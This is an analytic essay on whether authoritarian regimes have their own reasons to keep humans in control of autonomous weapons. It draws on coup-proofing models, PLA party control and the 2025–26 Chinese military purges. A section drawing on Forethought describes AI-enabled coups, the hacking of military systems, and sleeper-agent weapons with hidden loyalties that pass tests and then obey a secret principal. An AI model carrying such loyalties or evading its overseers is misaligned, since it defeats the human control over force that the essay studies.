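# Whether authoritarian militaries have their own reasons to keep humans in control of lethal force

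## The claim that autocracies will let machines kill freely, and what human control can mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 in meetings under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and campaigners want them to agree on a ban. A common reply is that China, Russia and other autocracies will let machines make lethal decisions without restraint, so a democracy that restricts its own use of these weapons will only fight at a disadvantage.

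The claim that autocracies will let machines kill freely rests on the idea that autocrats distrust their soldiers and would be glad to need fewer of them. But the same distrust could also make them wary of autonomous weapons. A ruler who fears losing power has reason to worry about anyone or anything that can use force without his permission, and a weapon that picks its own targets would not obviously ease that worry. Whether authoritarian militaries have their own reasons to keep people in control of lethal force is therefore an open question, and much of the answer depends on which people would have that control.

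### Who makes the claim, and on what grounds

In December 2015 Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, offered the claim as a hypothesis in a speech at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He said that regimes that regard people as "the weak link in the cog" and do not trust them "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*). As evidence, he said the Soviet Union had conceived its system for finding and striking targets as a completely automated one. He also cited a forecast by Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, that a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations independently might soon exist.

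This support is thin, because Gerasimov's forecast is about technology and doesn't address whom the Kremlin trusts, and the Soviet design is a single case from a state that no longer exists. Work was also arguing for American spending on artificial intelligence and autonomy, and the contrast with authoritarian armies let him present the American programme as one built around people. At another appearance, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Democracy's Tactical Advantage*, he made a flattering assumption about his own side, that young people raised in a democracy will keep operating when their networks fail because American commanders rely on their initiative. He did allow in the 2015 speech that competition might push authoritarian armies to give their own people more initiative too.

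At a Washington Post event, Work gave a reason that has nothing to do with weak links. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reports him saying that authoritarian regimes might find independently acting weapons attractive because such weapons would consolidate the ability to act among a handful of leaders. A ruler who buys autonomous weapons for that reason is taking control from his officers rather than giving it up.

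The political scientist Heather Roff's essay for Duck of Minerva, *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), considers how autonomous weapons could help a ruler stay in power at home. It starts from work by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who argue that a leader stays in office by rewarding the supporters he cannot do without. A leader who rules by violence must also keep the people who carry it out content. Autonomous weapons linked to systems that track movements, faces and online activity would need no pay, status or favours, and a leader who had them could intimidate supporters he now has to reward. Roff presented this scenario as hypothetical. She answered the objection that rulers always need institutions, and institutions always need people, by saying that the world has never seen a system of oppression like this. That is true, but it also means that no existing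 case supports her argument.

Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, makes a military version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He starts from coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to stop his own armed forces from overthrowing him, which often weaken their ability to fight. Pilots in a fighter squadron could turn their weapons against the regime. With robotic systems, loyalists could instead run larger units from central command posts that the regime controls. The general argument, called the substitution thesis, is that leaders who distrust their officers will use AI in their place.

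Yet the example is one of fewer people, and fewer is some way from none. Horowitz has remotely piloted systems in mind as well as systems that use AI, and a remotely piloted aircraft still has a pilot, who now sits where the regime can watch him. A reader had made much the same point about riot control in a comment beneath the Duck of Minerva essay: operators could be few, digital records could expose what each of them did, and a handful of armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators. None of this requires a machine to choose whom to kill. Horowitz himself writes, in discussing nuclear forces, that militaries like to have full control over their weapons and so have strong incentives not to delegate it fully to machines. (To delegate is to give a decision to a subordinate or a machine that can then act without asking.)

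Machines may also not replace people as neatly as the thesis requires. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) describes democracies and autocracies alike trying to replace soldiers with autonomous systems, but argues that computers have historically created more work for people, who must design, supply, repair and correct them. He cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence project. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only through changes made in the field, sometimes by programmers flown out to ships by helicopter. A suspicious ruler may therefore need fewer pilots but more programmers, whom he would have to trust.

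Despite such doubts, the assumption reached official advice. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel that Work led with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the US government to reject a global ban on AI weapons (The Next Web, *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls*, 2021). The commission wrote that commitments from states such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). Its draft added that a ban would put no political pressure on the states most likely to misuse the weapons (Information Age, *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*). Critics replied that the commission's proposals risked driving an irresponsible arms race (BBC, *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*).

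The commission's formal judgements are more guarded. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* reports "little evidence" that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures for responsible design and lawful use, but this reflects only what Americans could see. The same chapter recommends asking Russia and China to pledge that only humans will authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission conceded that nobody could verify the pledge but thought it might still improve stability, since a state has less incentive to build a risky launch system if it is confident that its rivals are not building one. It therefore saw possible value in this unverifiable promise from Moscow and Beijing, though it had treated another as probably empty. It also called it unclear whether the two governments shared American concerns about nuclear automation, and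 it gave no account of what they want.

US officials were warning in 2021 that Russia and China lack the West's ethical self-restraint in automating the battlefield, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army*. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robotics at the research organisation CNA, answered that Russian defence ministry statements resemble the American position in leaving the final decision to strike to a person, because a machine cannot reproduce a soldier's full experience of deciding. He did not claim that this settled the matter, and the ministry and its institutes also discuss full autonomy as almost inevitable.

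The dispute affects how much states would have to concede to reach an agreement. If autocracies will let machines kill freely, states that keep humans in control accept slower weapons and get nothing in return, and a treaty would require their rivals to make a concession they don't want to make. If autocratic rulers need control for their own purposes, human control is partly a shared interest, and negotiators can look for rules that each side would want to keep anyway. The interest is only partly shared because "control" covers several different things.

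### What human control can mean

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system much as above, as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. Horowitz pointed out to the podcast host Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some forty militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s, mostly with simple rule-based software.

Specialists classify human control by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. Bendett told Breaking Defense of several Russian projects in which a robot is meant to find its own way to the target and then wait for approval. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop an attack. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, can work this way. When too many missiles approach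 at once, an operator switches on its automatic mode and can stand by to switch it off. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved after the weapon is activated. Horowitz's example is a munition that nobody can recall. It flies to an area, turns on its seeker, compares successive images with what it has learned of Russian tanks, and attacks when it finds a match.

Real weapons do not always fit these positions. Some Ukrainian drones have a person in the loop for most of the flight but not at the end. They have terminal autonomy, which means they can finish an attack alone after an operator has chosen the target or area. As Horowitz explained to Schneider, Russian jamming kept breaking the link between pilot and drone, and a drone that can cover the last kilometre without the link can still reach its target.

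A person can also be in the loop without exercising any real control. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those who worked without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its recommendations even against their training and other indicators that were entirely correct. Horowitz also notes that in 2003, false confidence in the Patriot missile system's identification of friend and foe led to friendly fire. The same overreliance can undermine the use of a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information and proposes options or targets to a commander but does not fire weapons itself.

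Meaningful human control is a standard meant to rule this out by requiring that a person understand, judge and be able to stop a use of force, and not merely be present. Supporters of a ban apply it to each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) describes the weapons at issue as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

American policy does not require a human to approve every attack. NSCAI endorsed the Pentagon's rule that human judgement must be involved in decisions to take life, and added that the kind of involvement will vary with the time available, the situation and the weapon. Work said that only humans should decide on lethal force, but made an exception for defence against attacks at machine speed. Any comparison with China and Russia has to apply the same standard to every country. It cannot expect Russia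 to have a human approve every attack if it accepts a human authorising only the launch in the United States.

All these terms concern the person nearest the weapon, and a ruler may worry about that person first, so two more terms are needed. Operator judgement is control by the person who uses or supervises the weapon and can refuse or abort an attack. Central control is control by the ruler or high command over who uses force, when and where.

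Suppose a high command orders the release of several hundred armed drones over a strip of coast. Headquarters has set the boundaries, the hour and the type of target, and no subordinate could have launched the drones without its code. Once in the air, they search the strip and attack whatever matches. Central control is high, but there is no operator judgement, because nobody at headquarters or on the coast can look at a single target and decide to spare it. A ruler who fears mutiny could be content with this weapon, even though nobody could intervene to spare a fishing boat that strayed into the strip.

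An infantry patrol out of radio contact is the reverse, because every soldier can hold his fire but the capital controls very little. The two kinds of control can even conflict, since soldiers' ability to refuse an order protects the people they are told to shoot, and a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd dreads that refusal. Evidence that an autocrat wants control over force is therefore not evidence that he wants anyone to judge individual attacks. He might tighten his own control by letting machines pick the targets, as Work suggested in remarks the Daily Herald reported.

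### Telling an interest from a concession

A government may keep people in control of lethal force because it wants to or because others want it to, and its weapons can look the same in both cases. Restraint is evidence of the government's own interest when it puts the government at a disadvantage, when nobody outside demanded it, and when it continues after a rival moves ahead.

The first thing to consider is what a military gives up by keeping humans in control, because often it gives up nothing. Bendett told Breaking Defense that all Russian ground robots and drones then operated under constant human supervision, but also that the technology did not yet allow truly autonomous systems. Supervision reveals little about a state's motives when the state has no alternative. In Ukraine, where jamming is a threat, an army that insists on a live link until the moment of attack will lose drones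 that terminal autonomy would have brought to the target. If it keeps requiring the link despite those losses, it values something the link provides.

Outside demand for human control matters because states often address their statements about it to foreign audiences. A diplomat may be trying to embarrass a rival or reassure a neutral country. An internal regulation or launcher lock that the state kept secret can't serve those purposes, so it is better evidence that the military has its own reasons to keep humans in control.

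If a state's restraint ends as soon as a rival fields something faster, that restraint was conditional. Conditional restraint can still be worth having, and the nuclear pledge that NSCAI proposed relies on it, but it lasts only as long as each side believes the other is holding back too. Dropping human approval in a desperate war is weaker evidence of a state's motives, because the state may have valued that approval but valued survival more.

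Even when a military's restraint puts it at a disadvantage, is unprompted and lasts, the reasons for it may not be peculiar to autocracy. Horowitz stresses that militaries want their systems to work, and officers under any government have reason to hold back a machine they have not tested enough. This self-interest should weaken as the machines improve, but a ruler's fear of armed force he does not command would not fade for that reason.

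To judge what leaders and officers have reason to want, one can look at theories of how rulers control armies, the institutions through which the Chinese and Russian leaderships watch their commanders, and the military writing of both countries. Nuclear command, procurement, battlefield use and negotiating positions help show what they build, use and promise.

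## What theories of rulers and their armies predict

A ruler needs armed forces to defeat his enemies, but forces strong enough to do that are also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups made up more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A ruler can protect himself by keeping his army weak, as Muammar Qaddafi did in Libya after taking power in a coup, but a weak army may lose to his other enemies.

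Autonomous weapons seem to offer rulers a stronger army without adding people who might turn on them. Whether they could strengthen an army without endangering the ruler depends on why armies turn on rulers, and theorists disagree about that. Their formal models describe what a ruler and a general with certain aims would do, but cannot show that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin has those aims. The models also don't include machines, so any conclusions about autonomous weapons have to be inferred from them.

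### How an outside threat affects a general's loyalty

McMahon and Slantchev dispute the usual view that a ruler with dangerous enemies runs a high risk of a coup because he needs a strong army. They argue that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. When Malian soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, the state still faced a Tuareg rebellion. A general gains little from a coup if the enemy is likely to destroy the new government too.

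In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is then in power faces a threat from outside the government, which may be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. Staying loyal and surviving is worth *b*, a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the existing order treats people like him. Attempting a coup lowers his payoff by *c* whether or not it succeeds.

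A force of strength *S* beats an opponent of strength *T* with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). The general's strength is his competence multiplied by his resources, and the ruler's own guard has a strength of 1. A loyal general can therefore expect *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*). A rebel has to beat the guard and then the outside threat, so he can expect *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*. Comparing the two shows that the general stays loyal whenever

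*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.3 in their graphs. With these values, a general whose army has a strength of 4 would succeed in a coup four times out of five. If the outside threat also has a strength of 4, he would defeat it only half the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 to him and a coup 0.1, so he stays loyal. If the threat has a strength of 1, loyalty is worth 0.2 and a coup 0.34. He then rebels because he expects to survive and enjoy the result.

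A ruler who knows how large the threat is can prevent a coup by giving the general a weaker army. With a general as competent as the one in the graphs, the best army for meeting a threat of strength 1 would have a strength of 3, but the general would use that army against the ruler. The ruler can safely give him a strength of only about 2.2, which lowers the chance of defeating the threat from 75 to 69 per cent. In the model, the ruler always accepts this lower chance, so coups never happen when both sides know the size of the threat. They become possible when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does and finds that the ruler has armed him against a threat that doesn't exist.

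Studies that find fewer coups during wars and crises fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, that generals who are busy fighting have fewer opportunities to plot. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that it is hard to measure how far a ruler and his generals disagree about a threat. Their example from Iraq is suggestive, because Saddam Hussein loosened his restrictions on the army during the war with Iran, when its soldiers were fighting for the survival of the state.

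### What machines would change for the general

This model treats machines as part of the resources the general commands, not as a substitute for him. Suppose drones double his army's strength from 4 to 8, while the threat stays at 4 and the ruler's guard is unchanged. Loyalty is then worth about 0.17 to the general and a coup about 0.29, so a previously loyal general rebels. He would stay loyal only if the threat rose to about 9. Giving the drones to the ruler's personal guard would instead make a coup less attractive. For a ruler who fears a coup, who commands the machines therefore matters more than how autonomous they are.

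Machines might also make a coup easier to organise. Plotters normally have to win over or neutralise the units outside the plot. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that this may be very hard in a huge and complicated army, which could explain why the armies of the Soviet Union, North Korea and China stayed out of power. Xi's purges of his own generals suggest, however, that he doesn't take the army's staying out of power for granted. A commander whose brigade is mostly robots has fewer officers to persuade. The danger would vary with the weapon. Submarines and fighter jets may help against a foreign enemy without being very useful in a coup, so an autonomous torpedo should worry a ruler less than a battalion of armed ground robots near the capital.

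Many scholars believe that dictators choose loyal officers over competent ones, and some think that dictators pick poor officers on purpose. McMahon and Slantchev argue instead that a ruler must pay for an army's resources but not for its general's competence, so he does better with an excellent general and a small army than with a fool who wastes a large one. The same reasoning suggests that a ruler would want good autonomous weapons rather than clumsy ones, and would keep central control by holding back what a commander needs to use them, such as ammunition or launch codes.

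The model implies that a ruler's fear of coups should be weakest in a grave war whose danger is obvious to everyone. The military case for faster weapons is also strongest then, so fear of coups may do little to restrain autonomous weapons. The ruler might give his generals weapons that he would have kept locked up in peacetime. In a long peace, he and his generals have more room to disagree about what the army needs, and the risk of a coup rises.

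### Soldiers who refuse to fight an uprising

McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general gets nothing if the outside threat wins. That is plausible when the enemy would kill him, but many armies outlast the governments they served. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) builds its model on this possibility. Soldiers can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by declining to defend him against a popular uprising or a rebellion.

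Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. Their soldiers have little reason to risk much for the ruler if the next government will keep them on. A large threat therefore makes a competent army loyal only if the opposition is so radical that it endangers the whole ruling elite, including the officers. A dictator has good reason to put competence first only when he faces such opponents.

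In *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, Paine sets out an earlier version of the argument, which compares a professional army with a "personalist" one, whose members owe their positions to the dictator. Personalist soldiers have worse prospects than professionals under any successor, so they have more reason to fight for the dictator. Against non-revolutionary opponents, he does not have to choose between loyalty and effectiveness, because the loyal personalist army is also better at repression. A strong revolutionary movement pushes him towards a professional army, which raises the risk of a coup.

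An army can abandon a ruler by doing nothing, and soldiers may do so to save themselves or their prospects under the next government. A machine has no such interests, so once it has its orders it will not stand aside out of self-interest. This gives a ruler a stronger reason to delegate force to machines than fear of a coup does, because whoever takes command of the machines can still use them in a coup.

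The people who run the machines, however, still have prospects under a new ruler. A drone engineer has skills that almost any successor would want, which puts him in much the same position as Paine's professional soldier. He could leave the drones in their hangar and wait to see who wins. The ruler could respond by choosing operators who would fall with him, such as relatives or men implicated in earlier killings. Automation makes this easier because he needs so few operators, and they can still decide whom each weapon attacks.

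### The case for delegation

In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Horowitz warned that a debate about such weapons confined to wealthy democracies might miss important trends. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he wrote that handing some military decisions to algorithms is "inherently attractive" to autocracies because they do not trust their people. He thought other countries had reasons to do so too, since democracies want to spare their soldiers and rich countries with small populations want to replace recruits they cannot find. He also wrote of "some elements" of decision-making, which could mean planning or logistics as easily as the choice of a target.

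The same article gives reasons why armies might be slow to adopt the technology. Senior commanders are more likely to trust a system if it behaves predictably and they can explain what it does, and military organisations resist machines that threaten their most prestigious jobs. Horowitz attributes the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers autonomously, to this kind of resistance. Under a ruler who is suspicious of his officers, their resistance might have less effect, and he may even favour a weapon because it makes his generals less important.

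Roff's essay for Duck of Minerva, which imagined a ruler using autonomous weapons to intimidate his own supporters, argued that a regime that relies on human enforcers is always in a precarious position because people are corruptible, jealous and fickle. She acknowledged that a population under constant surveillance and terror might eventually rise up, but wrote that this would depend on the regime's money, foreign aid and technology, and that a few rulers who survived in this way would set an example for others. The reader who commented on the essay added that robots could make repression less conspicuous, because a government with fewer police officers to protect could rely more on nonlethal force and give protesters fewer powerful symbols.

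*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, takes the argument furthest. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, which it says is far beyond what existed at the time of writing. With such systems, a head of state could replace soldiers with machines loyal to him alone. He would no longer depend on people who might refuse an illegal or unethical order, and Forethought calls that reluctance a crucial check on power throughout history. He would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

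The point about battalions is less comforting for a ruler who is already in power. If a few battalions' worth of obedient machines can keep him in office, anyone else who gains command of them can use them to remove him.

### The case for keeping control

An autonomous weapon can use force that nobody ordered. For example, an autonomous patrol boat might mistake a foreign coastguard vessel for a target and sink it, leaving the ruler to choose between an apology and a war he did not want. A human captain could make the same mistake, but a fault in shared software could cause it on every boat in the fleet within the same hour. Speed makes the problem worse because a faster war gives a ruler less time to stop it. Horowitz notes that fighting at machine speed can greatly increase the pace of operations even when people still make the final decisions about lethal force.

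Someone could also take over the weapons by hacking them. Forethought describes an attacker with much better cyber capabilities than everyone else who seizes some military systems and disables others. It adds that the systems of 2025 were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for hacking to bring about a coup, so the danger grows as militaries automate. An army of conscripts is hard to take over because a foreign intelligence service would have to persuade a great many people to change sides.

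The developer might not need to break in. Forethought warns that a company executive could build hidden loyalties into a system, which would pass its security tests and obey its official commanders until whoever it was secretly loyal to gave an order. Researchers have trained small demonstrations of such "sleeper agents", although Forethought judged in 2025 that putting secret loyalties into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. A ruler who bought his weapons from a single supplier would have particular reason to worry, because that supplier might be the only organisation with enough expertise to inspect them.

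Even machines built to obey the ruler need a way to recognise him, perhaps a code or a cryptographic key. If conspirators arrest him and take the key, the machines will obey them, whereas a human bodyguard might notice that the ruler has been arrested. Somebody also has to issue the keys, install updates and decide what the software counts as a hostile act, and those people can harm the ruler in much the way his generals could. The comment on Roff's essay raised a version of this problem for democracies, suggesting that cryptography might help to regulate the commands that automated forces accept but that overseeing the programming would be very hard. A dictator would need the same controls and would have fewer people he could trust to run them.

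Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It wrote this advice with democracies in mind, but an autocrat could adopt the parts that restrain his subordinates and exempt himself. This would resemble the older practice of dividing an army into rival forces.

### An illustration with invented numbers

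The considerations above conflict, and simple arithmetic with invented numbers can show when each of them matters. Suppose a ruler can assign a mission to an officer, an autonomous machine, or a machine supervised by a human operator.

Let *d* be the chance that the officer disobeys, *m* the chance that the machine malfunctions and *h* the chance that someone hijacks it. The capital letters stand for what each event would cost the ruler, with *D* = 100, *M* = 200 and *H* = 300. The expected losses are:

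- officer: *dD*
- autonomous machine: *mM* + *hH*
- supervised machine: 0.25*mM* + *hH* + 1 + 0.1*dD*

The supervisor prevents three-quarters of the loss from malfunctions but none of the loss from hijacking. Waiting for him and losing some weapons to jamming together add 1 to the loss. He can disobey too. His disobedience does a tenth as much damage as the officer's, because he can refuse an attack but cannot stage a coup.

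| Situation | Officer | Autonomous machine | Supervised machine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *d* = 0.05, *m* = 0.02, *h* = 0.01 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Officers become less loyal: *d* = 0.08 | 8 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Machines then improve: *m* = 0.005 | 8 | 4 | 5.05 |

The ruler at first relies on his officer. When he trusts officers less, he turns to machines, but he keeps a person supervising the machines because their mistakes would be damaging. Once malfunctions become rare, the drawbacks of keeping the supervisor outweigh the benefits, and the ruler removes him. When *d* is 0.08, this happens once the chance of a malfunction falls below 1.2 per cent.

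Distrust of officers therefore leads rulers first to supervised machines, rather than straight to full autonomy as simple versions of the substitution thesis suggest. But the ruler keeps human supervisors to deal with the machines' errors, and that reason disappears as the machines become more reliable.

The result depends on what the supervisor can do. In this example, the loss from hijacking is the same with or without him, so it affects whether the ruler buys machines but not whether he has them supervised. If the supervisor could also prevent half of that loss, the supervised machine's total in the last row would be 3.55, again lower than the autonomous machine's. A ruler who expects clever enemies might therefore keep human supervisors even for very reliable weapons.

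Regime security gives a ruler a lasting reason to keep central control of force. Disobedience, malfunction and hijacking all involve force that he did not authorise or could not direct, and he wants less of it whether he relies on human operators or autonomous weapons. Even if a weapon's targeting never fails, he will want to decide who can launch it, where it can go and when it must stop. Regime security gives him a reason to require an operator's judgement only while he trusts the operator more than the machine.

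### War abroad and repression at home

The numbers above fit a foreign war better than a crackdown. In a war, the ruler usually misses only one target when an operator declines to attack, but a machine that attacks the wrong target may draw another country into the fighting. The ruler and the people near the weapon often want the same thing from supervision, since neither wants to shoot down an airliner. In a foreign war, then, a ruler's self-interest could support something close to meaningful human control, at least until machines make fewer serious errors than people do.

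In a crackdown, one unit that lowers its rifles can show other soldiers that the regime is finished. An operator who refuses to release a weapon may then do as much damage as an officer, so his disobedience would count in full instead of at a tenth. With *d* at 0.08 and *m* back at 0.02, the ruler's loss would be 13 with the supervised machine, 8 with the officer and 7 with the autonomous machine. He would now choose autonomy even for the less reliable machine, which he would have supervised in a foreign war.

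A ruler could accept strict human approval for missiles aimed at a neighbouring country and still want riot-control robots that no sergeant can call off. Caution in one setting is therefore weak evidence of caution in the other.

Even repressive rulers have some reason to be cautious about autonomous weapons. A machine that opens fire on a peaceful march without orders could turn a protest the ruler would have survived into an uprising that overthrows him.

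## How China and Russia control their commanders

China and Russia both limit what a commander may decide alone. The Chinese Communist Party places its own officials beside commanders throughout the army. The Russian leadership relies more on a powerful headquarters in Moscow and on security services that watch the army from outside. These arrangements are much older than military AI, and a new weapon would have to fit into them. They are a fair guide to who could order the weapon's release, but a much weaker guide to what it could then do by itself.

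### The Party inside the Chinese army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. It takes orders from the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Party committees lead the units below the commission, and a military commander and a political commissar jointly head each unit, according to The Strategist's *How China commands its ‘people’s army’*. The commissar is a uniformed Party official and usually runs the committee, with the commander as his deputy. The PLA's predecessor, the Red Army, assigned its first commissars in 1929. Political officers have served at every level from the company up since the 1930s, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*.

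According to the US Army's Transformation and Training Command, T2COM (2025), the staff in this structure draws up a plan, the Party committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the Party, and the commander gives the final approval. In the American army, the staff's plan goes straight to the commander. The Chinese political officer has no say in the commander's professional evaluation but reports on the commander's loyalty.

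A PLA commander may take an urgent tactical decision alone if he justifies it to the party committee afterwards, according to research summarised in Air University's *PLA Organization and Command Culture*. The exception exists because waiting for a committee to meet could lose a battle. The committee otherwise remains the main decision-making body, even in combat. A commander who acts alone takes a personal risk, because if he fails he must explain himself to a committee that includes the man who reports on his loyalty. Waiting for approval is safer for him even if he loses the position, since he has at least followed procedure.

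A brigade's Party committee could decide whether to send armed drones into a valley, at what hour and against which types of vehicle. It could use the same procedures to govern the release of autonomous weapons, which would give the Party central control without relying on an operator's judgement. Some committees might prefer autonomous drones, because an operator can abort an attack without the committee's approval, whereas an autonomous drone has only the instructions the committee approved.

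PLA doctrine calls for more initiative than this. It prescribes mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) finds that Xi's centralisation of decisions and insistence on Party discipline conflict with that doctrine. The rigidity may not last. Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) notes that Chinese political leaders have long worried about over-centralised command. But leaders can want officers to take initiative and still fear those who do, and officers deciding how much to take will probably pay more attention to their commissars than to the doctrine.

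Tight control may also reduce what the PLA gains from AI. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, wrote for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that centralised decision-making may inhibit the PLA's use of decision-support systems. A program that finds a target in ten seconds saves little time if the lieutenant who sees it needs an hour to get permission. To avoid that delay, the PLA could let the lieutenant decide, or connect the program to the weapon and leave him out of the decision.

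### Xi's authority over the generals

Under the Chairman Responsibility System, final authority over the armed forces belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission rather than to its members collectively. Snape points out in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the state constitution has provided for this since 1982, but the Party charter did not mention it until 2017. The omission mattered because China formally has two commissions with the same members, one belonging to the Party and one to the state. After a change of leadership, the state commission takes office some months later than the Party commission. In a crisis during those months, two chairmen might have given conflicting orders.

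According to Mulvenon's *The Yuan Stops Here*, military media began to stress the system in late 2014 and contrasted it with an earlier "vice-chairman" system. The contrast suggested that the vice-chairmen, who are normally generals, had held power that belonged to the chairman. *Xi Jinping in Command* treats Xi's measures as an attempt to solve a principal–agent problem, in which the person giving orders depends on people who know more than he does and want different things. A civilian leader learns about the real condition of military units mostly from the generals who command them.

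Xi also separated the officers who build forces from those who use them. According to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, his reforms took the army, navy, air force and rocket force out of the operational chain of command and left them mainly to plan, train and equip forces. Regional theatre commands direct operations instead. An admiral who spends ten years developing a fleet of armed robotic boats would not expect to command it in a war, which should make the fleet less dangerous to Xi.

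But formal authority does not guarantee obedience. In a speech in January 2026, Xi complained that officials ignored some directives or carried them out incorrectly, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). He was speaking about the whole Party, which has more than a hundred million members. A leader with that complaint could easily see the appeal of machines that follow instructions exactly.

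### The purges of 2025 and 2026

The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Party had expelled nine senior generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, its former head of political work. That left the commission with four members, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*. On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced an investigation of two more, Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Snape notes that the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, accused them in an editorial the same day of "seriously trampling on" the Chairman Responsibility System.

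Zhang and Liu were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, according to Lim (2026) in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. By August the commission consisted of Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who had spent his career in discipline inspection. Lim says he never commanded troops in the field, but he once led a platoon, according to UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, a summary of Japan Times reporting.

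Since then the Party has promoted the remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, and left the other seats empty. On 21 September its leadership expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu and sent their cases to military prosecutors. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gave the official findings that they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the Party and taken bribes for promotions. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reported that a plenum, or full meeting, of the Party's Central Committee raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo in late October. The plenum also confirmed penalties against 34 senior figures, 16 of them military, according to RTP's *China promove general responsável por combate à corrupção militar ao Politburo*. Its communiqué named nobody to the vacant seats, and in early December the commission still had two members.

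The gaps extend well below the commission. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones. At the October plenum, observers had to use the insignia on officers' uniforms to work out who was probably running the theatre commands, according to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

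Lim argued in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single plenum. He took Xi's failure to do so as a sign that Xi either accepted some loss of readiness in exchange for loyalty or saw the commission as increasingly ceremonial. Xi did not refill it at the October plenum either, which strengthens that argument. But he may also be waiting for the Party congress in late 2027, or he may not know whom to appoint. In December the commission issued new rules on promotions. PLA Daily admitted in a commentary on the rules that judging officers' political loyalty remains difficult, especially when they hide their motives, according to RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política*.

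These purges are strong evidence that Xi distrusts his generals, but weaker evidence of what he wants from machines. Lim links the two, citing a March 2026 article in Foreign Affairs by Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They suggested the leadership might use decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. This is a mild form of the substitution thesis, because such a system would replace some of an officer's knowledge and judgement, but the officer would still give the order.

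Lim doubts that it would work, because officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that everything is ready, and software that relies on their reports will repeat the error and make it look precise. The commission knows that such reporting happens, since disciplinary regulations it issued at the end of 2025 warned against false war preparations and fabricated training results. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* makes a similar argument about filtered intelligence, but with little direct evidence from inside the PLA.

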